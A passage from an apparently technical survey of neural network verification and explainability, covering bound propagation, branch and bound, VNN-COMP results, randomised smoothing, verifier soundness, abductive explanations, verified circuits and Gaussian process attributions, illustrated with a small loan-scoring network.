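where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. In the loan network the first ReLU is at least 0.8 and the second is at most 0.2, so y is at least 0.6. This is true but too low to prove acceptance. The first ReLU reaches its minimum at (0.4, 0.4) and the second its maximum at (0.6, 0.4), and no applicant is in both places.

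The error grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with intervals in the middle of several digit-recognition networks. This changed the final bounds by about 6 in the 256×4 network and by almost 800 in the deeper 256×6 network.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how values depend on the inputs. If the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

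λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. In the loan network the upper line is r ≤ 0.5d + 0.1, which gives

y ≥ x1 + x2 − (0.5d + 0.1) = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.1.

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.4, 0.4), where it equals 0.7. The mixed-integer encoding gives the same line if a can take any value between 0 and 1, so the relaxation only drops the requirement that the ReLU be either on or off.

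CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, works backwards from the output of a deep network, replacing each ReLU with a line until the bound depends only on the inputs. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes λ to make the bound as tight as possible. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes it looser. Adjusting slopes would not help with the loan network, because a lower bound on y uses only the upper line, which is fixed.

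### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits X into smaller cases when the first bound is too loose. The loan network splits naturally on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 is at most x2, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.8. If x1 is larger, y = 2·x2, which is also at least 0.8. In both cases y clears the threshold, so the lender accepts everyone in the square.

| Method | Lower bound on y for changes up to 0.1 | Largest change for which it proves acceptance |
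|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 | 0.0625 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.7 | 0.083 |
| Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 | 0.8 | 0.125 |

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges produces four smaller squares, and linear relaxation then guarantees a score of 0.75 in the worst of them. That is just enough in exact arithmetic, but a rounding error could invalidate the proof. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. For image networks, which have thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on the ReLUs.

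The speed of this search depends on how quickly a verifier can bound each case. β-CROWN avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for every case. If d is positive in one case, subtracting βd from a lower bound, for any β ≥ 0, cannot raise the bound in that case, so the minimum over the whole of X is still a valid bound there. The verifier looks for the β that makes this minimum highest. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a graphics processor can compute bounds for up to hundreds of thousands of cases at once.

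### Tree ensembles

Decision trees need a different verification method because their outputs jump instead of changing gradually. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of inputs. A program can verify a single tree by listing the leaves whose boxes overlap X and checking their outputs, which takes time proportional to the number of leaves.

An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, and a single input may not be able to reach the lowest-valued leaf in every tree. Suppose one tree gives 0.5 when x1 is at most 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise, while another gives 0.2 when x1 is at most 0.45 and 0.6 otherwise. For x1 between 0.4 and 0.6, adding the two lowest outputs gives a lower bound of 0.3. But no applicant can have x1 both above 0.5 and at most 0.45, and the true minimum is 0.7.

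An exact verifier must therefore search for a set of leaves, one per tree, whose boxes all overlap, using either a mixed-integer solver or branch and bound. The problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. A small tree can represent each clause of a 3-SAT formula by outputting 1 when the clause is true, so the ensemble's total can equal the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution.

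### ACAS Xu and the 2025 competition

Each ACAS Xu network has six ReLU layers and five outputs, and the lowest output determines the advice to the pilot. Researchers check four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. VNN-COMP now allows 116 seconds per problem.

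Seven verifiers completed the 2025 competition. The best tool on each of the 16 benchmarks in the main track received 100 points and the others a proportionate share. The table gives the results reported by Kaulen and colleagues. The errors include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply it.

| Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Errors, exact rule | Errors, tolerant rule |
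|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and it settled 2,575 problems. But 1,080 of the problems came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, so the total is weak evidence of how well the verifier handles large networks.

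The two error columns differ because of rounding. When the organisers reran the counterexamples on their own machines, some that had violated the property on the original hardware no longer did. The organisers therefore scored the competition a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed violating the property by up to one millionth. Each newly accepted counterexample counted against any verifier that had claimed a proof. This affected SobolBox most, since its "proofs" are failed searches for counterexamples, and 382 of them became errors. The change is harder to interpret for the other tools because the looser rule could penalise a correct proof, which the 2026 rules prevent.

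### The 2026 competition and the size of networks

The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. A Stony Brook University team built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation, and stops there without splitting the problem into smaller ones. It came ninth of 13, ahead of some more elaborate tools, though several of those entered only part of the competition.

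The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its properties allow anywhere from one pixel value to all of them to change. A very large network can still be easier to verify if only a few inputs vary. Some networks in another benchmark have up to 67 million parameters but just two inputs. The competition's two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, but they are challenging because all 3,072 inputs can change and because the α,β-CROWN team, which contributed this benchmark, left out the images that simple methods could handle.

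Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof of robustness around an image for a network of about 3.8 million parameters that sorts small images into 100 classes. Memory is a major obstacle to verifying larger networks. Computing linear bounds for 2,048 inputs at once took almost 27 gigabytes on a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. Dividing the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes for individual ReLUs used more memory than the weights, and dividing the weights does not solve that problem.

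### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses only a network's outputs, so it can work on networks too large for bound propagation. It builds a new classifier g from the original classifier f. To classify x, g makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, runs f on the noisy copies, and returns the most common label.

Suppose that f gives label A to a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, and that someone then moves x by δ. The noisy copies now cluster around x + δ, and the ratio of a point's new likelihood to its old one depends only on its position along the direction of δ. The probability of label A falls the most if f assigns A to exactly the points where this ratio is lowest. These points fill a half-space on the opposite side from the move.

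For this half-space to have probability p around x, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. After the move the boundary is closer by the length of δ, and the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is the lowest value that any classifier f could produce. Label A is certain to keep its majority while the value is above one half, that is, while

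‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. At a distance of 0.3, A would still get at least 75 percent of the vote.

With noise of σ = 0.1, the network accepts the loan applicant about 88 percent of the time, which gives a radius of about 0.118. The nearest applicant whom the original network rejects is just over 0.125 away in a straight line. The radius of 0.118 applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes the majority vote, so a lender who kept using the original network would get no guarantee from smoothing.

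In practice p is unknown and must be estimated from a sample. If 9,100 out of 10,000 noisy copies get label A, we can say with 99.9 percent confidence that p is at least 0.9. The certificate then has up to a 0.1 percent chance of relying on a bound that is too high. Larger radii soon require many more copies. With σ = 0.5 and the same confidence, a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies supports a radius of 1.23, and a unanimous vote of 100,000 raises it only to 1.91. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the inputs harder to classify.

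If the sample estimate is correct, the guarantee holds for every input within the radius, including any an adversary might choose. But the radius is a straight-line distance, so it allows very little change to each value when all of them change at once. For an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.64 allows every value to change by only about 0.0016, less than half a step on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

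For networks too large for exact analysis, NNV3 uses conformal inference to give a different statistical guarantee. It runs the network on a sample of inputs from X and computes a range that should contain the output with a stated probability. Unlike a smoothing certificate, this guarantee applies to the original network, but the outputs for some inputs in X may fall outside the range.

### When verifiers are wrong

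The competition usually cannot detect a false proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Troxell and colleagues therefore built 225 problems in which the classifier is mathematically guaranteed to be robust, and ran five leading verifiers on them.

One of their constructions uses pairs of ReLUs with the same input s:

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b greater than c.

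The difference is never negative, so a network that adds up many such pairs has a guaranteed minimum. A verifier that relaxes the two ReLUs separately can still compute a negative lower bound.

Several verifiers reported counterexamples that could not exist, many because of numerical tolerances. Such errors appeared when the permitted change was 99.9 percent of the exact robustness radius. For the loan applicant, this would be a change of 0.124875, at which the lowest score is 0.75025, so even a small tolerance could make an acceptance look like a rejection. In a separate test on classifiers known not to be robust, Troxell and colleagues found a more serious fault in a popular verifier, which mishandled "either-or" conditions on the output and reported false properties as proved. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

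SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team contributed to VNN-COMP, tests for this more dangerous kind of error. Every problem in it has a counterexample, so any claimed proof must be wrong. The counterexamples are hidden so that standard searches are unlikely to find them. Benchmarks like this can expose a faulty verifier, but passing them does not show that the verifier's next proof is correct.

### Proofs that another program can check

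A verifier can instead write out its reasoning for a smaller, simpler program to check. Marabou can produce a proof as a tree that branches at each split, with an argument at the end of each branch that no counterexample exists there. For the loan network, the tree has two branches. Where x1 is at most x2, adding x1 ≥ 0.4 to x2 ≥ 0.4 gives y ≥ 0.8. Where x1 is larger, doubling x2 ≥ 0.4 gives the same result. The checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every applicant and that the arithmetic is right, so it does not matter how the verifier found the proof. Such proofs would be particularly useful for a program like Vibecheck, whose code came largely from an AI model.

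The proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and verifiers have to switch off some of their optimisations to produce it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging neurons that have similar bounds, which gives a smaller network whose output range includes the original network's outputs. A complete proof would have to show both that the smaller network satisfies the property and that its range includes the original outputs. Elboher and colleagues expect this to make proofs smaller, but the proposal is still at the design stage and they have not yet measured the effect. The organisers of VNN-COMP say they eventually want to require proofs from every competitor.

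Even a checked proof may concern the wrong problem. The competition's original specification language, VNN-LIB, had no precise definition, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers implemented incompatible versions. Users also could not specify whether a property concerned real numbers or the floating-point numbers that computers use. The new version has explicit number types and a mathematical meaning for each statement, and Roy and colleagues formalised it in Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. But VNN-LIB refers to networks stored in a separate format, ONNX, which still has no formal definition.

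*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses differences between the network that developers verify and the one they run. Developers normally write a network in one program, export it to another format, and verify the exported copy. A mistake in the export, such as a different rule for padding the edges of an image, can leave them with a valid proof about the wrong network. TorchLean defines the network once in Lean 4, another proof-checking program, and uses that definition for training, running and verification. Lean can check bounds from an outside verifier against the definition, so developers no longer have to trust the verifier.

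The same definition can use real numbers, floating-point numbers or intervals, so developers can state which arithmetic a theorem covers. TorchLean runs the network on a graphics processor by calling code through a declared interface. George and colleagues do not claim to have verified that code, so it remains part of the trusted base.

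## Explanations that come with a proof

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A verifier that can settle whether a prediction might change can also help to explain it. The user holds some features at their actual values, lets the others vary, and asks the verifier whether the label can change. If it cannot, the fixed features are enough to guarantee the prediction, and they form an abductive explanation. Formally, a set of features S is an abductive explanation for an input x with label c(x), over a region X, if

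for all x′ in X: if x′i = xi for every i in S, then c(x′) = c(x).

The full set of features always passes this test, so researchers look for a minimal set, one that loses the guarantee if any feature is removed.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the label while all the others stay fixed. It resembles a counterfactual explanation, but it lists only the features to change, not their new values.

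Suppose a lender accepts anyone who owns a house, or who has both a job and savings, and an applicant has all three. The minimal abductive explanations are {house} and {job, savings}. To be rejected, the applicant would have to lose the house and one of the other two, so the minimal contrastive explanations are {house, job} and {house, savings}. Every abductive explanation must share a feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise the label could change while the features that supposedly guarantee it stayed the same. The minimal abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so a program can compute either kind from a complete list of the other.

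### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a minimal abductive explanation is to free one feature at a time:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether any input in the region now gets a different label.
3. If the verifier proves that none does, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end are the explanation.

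One pass over the features is enough to make the explanation minimal, because the algorithm keeps a feature only after finding a counterexample with that feature free, and freeing more features later cannot rule the counterexample out. If the verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm has to keep the feature. The explanation is then still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

In the loan network, each feature of the applicant at (0.5, 0.5) can vary by up to 0.2. With x2 fixed at 0.5 and x1 anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the score is at least 0.8, so the algorithm frees x1. If x2 can vary too, the range includes an applicant at (0.3, 0.3), who scores 0.6 and whom the lender rejects, so the algorithm keeps x2 fixed and the explanation is {x2}.

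That answer depends on the region. If the features can take any value from 0 to 1, an applicant at (0, 0.5) scores only 0.5, so fixing x2 is no longer enough. Fixing x1 alone also fails, so the explanation becomes {x1, x2}. If the features can move by at most 0.125, the lender accepts everyone in the region and the explanation is empty. An abductive explanation is therefore incomplete without its region.

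The result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm tests the features. For an applicant at (0.3, 0.7) whose features can each move by up to 0.2, fixing either feature alone guarantees a score of at least 0.8, but freeing both allows a score of 0.6. The algorithm returns {x2} if it tests x1 first and {x1} if it tests x2 first. A minimal explanation is also not always the smallest one. In the house example, an algorithm that tests the house first frees it and ends with {job, savings}, although {house} alone would be enough.

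### Faster searches for larger networks

An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the deletion algorithm may need 784 verification queries, each potentially slow. VeriX+, a program from 2024, saves time by testing batches of pixels and splitting a batch when the test fails. It must test the pixels in a batch jointly, because features that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together, as with the applicant at (0.3, 0.7).

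In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge similar neurons, as in the proposal for shorter proofs described earlier, so that each query takes less computation. The merged network outputs ranges that include the original network's outputs, so any set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original.

A query that fails on the merged network may still hold on the original, so the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the label changes there too, the feature must stay in the explanation. If not, the merging was too coarse, and the program splits some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 percent of the neurons and adds 10 percent at each step.

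Merging cut the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds on a digit classifier with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and from about six and a half hours to just under three on a traffic-sign classifier with two convolutional layers. When Bassan and colleagues stopped both methods after 100 seconds, the digit explanations averaged 204 pixels with merging and 409 without.

They also checked two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient features by sampling. At most 25 percent of the resulting explanations were sufficient, and on one set of photographs the rate was 3 percent for one method and zero for the other. This test is demanding for methods that aim only to be right with high probability, because a single counterexample makes an explanation fail.

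*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) identifies many features at once that can vary without changing the prediction. It uses the weights in a linear relaxation to calculate how much each feature could lower the bound on the output if it changed. Any group of features can vary together if the total amount by which they could lower the bound is less than the prediction's safety margin.

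The difficulty is that letting every feature move makes the bound loose. For the loan applicant at (0.5, 0.5) and movements of 0.2, relaxation gives

y ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.2.

This is 0.8 for the applicant, a margin of 0.05 above the threshold. Freeing x1 could lower this value by 0.1, so the method can free nothing. FAME therefore starts with the assumption that only a limited number of features move at once. If only one can move, the last term shrinks to 0.1 and the margin grows to 0.15. The method can then free x1 but not x2, which could lower the value by 0.3. FAME then recomputes the bounds with the freed features moving, along with a limited number of others, and repeats until it can free nothing more.

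The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to compute it. In the last column, VeriX+ removes any unnecessary features that FAME leaves behind.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
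| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME was faster on every network, but its explanations were larger on one of them, which can happen because minimal explanations differ in size. The networks are also small, with just 20 hidden neurons in the fully connected ones.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tested FAME on a deeper image classifier with five convolutional layers, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. They report that the complete procedure freed only 241, which is puzzling because its extra step can only free more pixels. Even with 476 pixels freed, more than half of the image remains in the explanation.

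### What a sufficient set leaves open

A proof of sufficiency shows that the other features cannot change the label within the region, but not that the model has a good reason for the label. If the message classifier described earlier labeled every message containing the word "Posting" as atheism, then {"Posting"} would be a valid abductive explanation. The proof can help a person notice the problem only if they know that the word should be irrelevant.

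The region may also be too small to matter. Bassan and colleagues let the free pixels in digits and traffic signs change by 0.01, or about two and a half steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They allowed only 0.001 for the photographs because the network was not very robust. That is about a quarter of a step, so the region contains no other image in the ordinary 8-bit format.

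An explanation that comes with a proof can still be hard to understand. Few people would learn much from a list of 200 pixels. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) therefore look for sufficient sets of larger visual parts. A prototype network compares patches of an image with stored examples, called prototypes, and scores each class by a weighted sum of the best matches. The usual explanation of a prediction shows the prototypes that matched best.

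In their example, a network tells royal penguins from emperor penguins using five prototypes. An image matches "royal beak" with a score of 8 and "emperor neck patch" with a score of 3, and the other three prototypes score 2 or less. The network classifies the image as a royal penguin by 115 to 47, and its explanation is the beak. But another image with the same royal beak score could match the emperor's beak at 6 and its neck patch at 7, and the network would classify that image as an emperor penguin by 137 to 115.

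A sufficient explanation needs the neck patch too. If the two highest scores are 8 for the royal beak and 3 for the neck patch, none of the other three scores can exceed 3. Even in its worst case, the royal penguin wins by 95 to 81. The last layer is linear, so a program can check this with simple arithmetic, without a verifier.

On real datasets, these explanations were often long. When Soria and colleagues added prototypes in order of their scores, they needed an average of 9 for handwritten digits, 25 for cars and 239 for birds. The ten best matches were usually too few to guarantee the prediction, except on digits. A second method, which uses the distances between prototypes to limit the unknown scores, needed fewer items on small images but thousands on some larger ones. Soria and colleagues conclude that the explanations are arguably not interpretable by humans, which weakens the claim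 that prototype networks are interpretable by design. Explanations were also longer for wrong predictions than for correct ones, so an unusually long explanation may help warn that a prediction is wrong.

### Certificates that an attribution is stable

Users often turn an attribution into a short list by keeping only the highest-scoring features. The list is stable if revealing a few more features of the same input does not change the prediction. One LIME explanation was unstable because revealing three more features changed the classifier's prediction from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef".

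This property is weaker than sufficiency. Hidden features are blanked out and a revealed feature always takes its original value, so the number of cases to check is finite, though it can be very large. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides each image into 196 patches and keeps 49. There are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three of the other 147, and nearly 10^15 ways to reveal ten.

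An earlier method, from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), avoids checking them all by changing the classifier. It averages the classifier's scores over many copies of the input, each of which keeps every feature with probability λ. A newly revealed patch appears in only a share λ of the copies, so it can change each class's average score, which lies between 0 and 1, by at most λ. If the top class leads by a margin g, revealing r patches cannot change the top class while 2λr is less than g. Since g is at most 1, the certificate cannot extend beyond 1/(2λ) patches, which is two when λ = 0.25. A smaller λ raises this limit but hides more of the image and makes the classifier less accurate. As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier.

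Jin and colleagues instead estimate how often the prediction survives. They reveal random sets of up to r extra features and record the share that leaves the label unchanged. To estimate this share to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For an error of 0.1 and 90 percent confidence, 150 are enough, whatever the size of the image or the model. The method works on the original classifier and for any attribution.

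If all 299 samples keep the label, then with 95 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of the possible sets would change it. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of "hard" stability, but 1 percent of 530,000 sets is still 5,300 possible failures. The sampling also favours large sets. When r is three, 98 percent of the sets contain exactly three patches, so the test would rarely try a single patch that changes the label by itself.

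In experiments on image classifiers, LIME and SHAP explanations were more stable than those from gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than random selections. The differences were less clear on a language model.

### Circuits proved to match the whole network

Abductive explanations concern a model's inputs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for circuits, which are small subsets of a network's internal components that reproduce its behaviour on some task. To test a circuit, they replace the values of all other components with constants, such as zero, and compare the outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs.

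A circuit can pass this test and fail on inputs very close to the sample. In the loan network, take the first ReLU as the circuit and set the second to zero. At (0.5, 0.5) the circuit and the network both output 1.0. At (0.6, 0.4) the circuit still outputs 1.0, but the network outputs 0.8.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule out such gaps with a verifier. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input in a region. Starting with the complete network, they remove one component at a time for as long as the proof succeeds. They compare the resulting circuits with circuits found by the same procedure using samples instead of proofs.

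| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

The components are neurons for the digits and convolutional filters for the rest. The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but took minutes to find instead of less than a second. The proof shows that a circuit's output matches the network's, but people still have to work out what each component does.

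Removing components one at a time may not give a minimal circuit. Suppose one component adds a quantity to the output and another subtracts it. Removing either breaks the circuit, but removing both makes no difference. Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring the circuit to match the network when the excluded components take any values they could reach in a region, not just one constant. They prove that, under certain conditions, adding components to a circuit that meets both requirements can never break it. A single pass of deletion then gives a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it.

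### Using an interpretation to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works internally can also make it easier to verify. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their proofs give a lower bound on accuracy over every possible input, not just those in a small region around an example.

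A program can try all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 percent on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by studying how the models work. Each model has a single attention layer, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. The layer then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates.

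Because the layer computes a weighted average, a model that succeeds on certain simple sequences must also succeed on more complicated ones. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which takes about 34 million operations. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. Proofs that use more of the interpretation need only about 2 million operations, but the best of them guarantees just 70.2 percent.

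The guarantee weakens because the proof must cover the worst case for anything the interpretation leaves out. For example, the shorter proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, so they must allow for every small deviation from that pattern. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models that followed the pattern more closely.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade interpretations, because a better interpretation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. But the grade also depends on the proof writer's skill. Without one algebraic technique for combining bounds, the 70.2 percent guarantee fell to 34.9 percent.

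When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the attention layer's matrices separately, each error was small, but they had no short argument that the errors would not reinforce one another. Assuming the worst at each step made the final bound useless. They expect the same difficulty in larger networks with many layers, and suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, which would no longer be a proof.

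## Explaining and certifying Gaussian processes

### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process is a supervised model that gives a range as well as a single number for each prediction. The user starts with a probability distribution over the unknown function f, under which the values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The training data then narrow this distribution.

The user's assumptions about f enter mainly through the kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

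k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−Σ (xj − x′j)² / (2ℓj²)).

Here s² is the variance of f before any data arrive. Each feature j has a lengthscale ℓj, which sets how far apart two inputs can be before the values of f there become nearly unrelated. Suppose that f has mean 0 before training and that each observation equals f plus normal noise with variance σ². After training, as Cai (2026) sets out in *Sparsity by Default*, f(x) is normal with

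mean(x) = kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y
variance(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ

where y lists the observations, K holds the kernel values between training inputs, and kₓ holds those between x and each training input.

The smallest example has a single noise-free observation of 1 at x = 0, with s = ℓ = 1. The formulas reduce to mean(x) = exp(−x²/2) and variance(x) = 1 − exp(−x²).

| x | Mean | Variance | Probability that f(x) is positive |
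|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 50% |

### What the stated uncertainty depends on

The last rows of the table show why Gaussian processes appeal to people who build safety-critical systems. Unlike an ordinary neural network, a Gaussian process gives a variance with each prediction, and this variance rises back to its prior value far from the data. An engineer can therefore program a controller to slow down or call for a human wherever the variance is high.

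The signal is reliable only if the kernel and the noise model are suitable. For the same observation, increasing the lengthscale from 1 to 3 raises the probability that f(1) is positive from 78 percent to 99.8 percent, while reducing it to 0.5 lowers the probability to 55 percent. With the lengthscale kept at 1, observation noise with variance 1 lowers the probability to 63 percent. The variance also doesn't depend on y. An observation of 100 instead of 1 would make the mean 100 times as large but leave the variance unchanged, however implausible that value was under the original assumptions.

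Users normally choose the lengthscales, s² and σ² by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed data after averaging over all functions f. With Ky = K + σ²I and N observations, its logarithm is

−½ yᵀKy⁻¹y − ½ log|Ky| − (N/2) log 2π.

The first term rewards fit, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything. In the one-observation example, Ky is 1 for every lengthscale, so the data cannot distinguish 0.5 from 3. More data help, but the usual calculation then treats the fitted values as known. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026), a paper on safe control, also holds them fixed when computing bounds on the model's error.

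### Lengthscales as a measure of relevance

If feature j has a very long lengthscale ℓj, f hardly changes along it. Many users therefore read 1/ℓj as the feature's relevance, a practice known as automatic relevance determination. David MacKay introduced the idea for neural networks and won a 1993 energy-forecasting contest with it. In an example from Cai, 120 observations depended on only one of two inputs. A Gaussian process fitted to them had a lengthscale of about 1.7 for that input and about 140 for the other.

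The measure is less reliable for comparing two inputs that both matter. *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) gives an example in which all the inputs are equally relevant, but those with nearly linear effects appear far less important than the rest. A function that bends quickly needs a short lengthscale, while a long one is enough for a straight line, however steep. A short lengthscale therefore indicates nonlinearity more than predictive value. *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017) adds that the data determine the ratio of lengthscale to amplitude better than they determine the lengthscale itself, which makes the relevance scores noisier.

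Lengthscales also depend on the units of the inputs, so a user has to put the inputs on a common scale before comparing their lengthscales. Because lengthscales describe the whole model, they don't help an applicant who wants to understand one decision.

### Shapley values with a covariance

Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, extend Shapley values to Gaussian processes with a method called GP-SHAP. Their value function is the average of f over inputs that share the features in S with the input being explained. Since f is random, so is this average. Each Shapley value is a weighted sum of such averages, and weighted sums of jointly normal quantities are jointly normal. If v lists the value of every subset of features and A holds the weights from Shapley's formula, the attributions φ follow

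φ ~ N(A·E[v], A·Cov[v]·Aᵀ).

The mean is the ordinary Shapley value of the model's mean function, and the covariance gives each attribution's uncertainty and how these uncertainties are related.

A case with one feature shows why the covariance matters. With a single baseline, the attribution is f(x) minus f at the baseline. In the one-observation example, with x = 1 and a baseline of 0.5, the two values of f have standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.47. If they were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.92. The correct figure is 0.40, because the values of a smooth function at nearby points tend to rise and fall together. This is below the 0.80 for f(x) itself, so an attribution can be more certain than the prediction it explains.

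GP-SHAP's intervals reflect uncertainty about f. When there are too many feature subsets to enumerate, sampling them introduces a separate error, and the BayesGP-SHAP variant adds the two variances. Chau and colleagues compared the methods on house prices in 20,640 Californian districts, described by eight features. An earlier method that measures only the sampling error gave every feature nearly the same interval, while the GP-SHAP intervals differed from feature to feature. Both sources of uncertainty generally shrank with more data and more subsets, and the sampling error shrank faster.

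On a dataset of 569 breast tumours, two measurements made contributions of similar average size to one prediction, but the model was much less certain about one of them, "worst fractal dimension". Chau and colleagues also ranked features over the whole dataset by the average absolute size of their attributions. When they included the uncertainty, "worst fractal dimension" overtook another feature, "worst concave points". This ranking needs careful interpretation, because uncertainty alone raises an average absolute value, so a feature can rank higher because the data provide little information about it. For example, an attribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an average absolute value of about 0.8.

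Even a narrow interval depends on the kernel and, as with ordinary Shapley values, on the choice of background distribution.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients takes slopes and adds them up along a line. Both steps are linear, so they turn a Gaussian process into another Gaussian process. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use this to derive the mean and variance of each attribution. For the squared-exponential kernel, they obtain an exact formula, which avoids approximating the integral with points along the line. They found that the exact formulas were more accurate and needed less computation than the approximations in common use.

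The attributions still add up to the difference between the prediction at the input and the prediction at the baseline, both for every function in the distribution and for their average. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, its attribution is exactly zero with zero variance. This certainty comes from the choice of baseline and is not evidence that the feature has no effect.

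### Exact attributions for additive kernels

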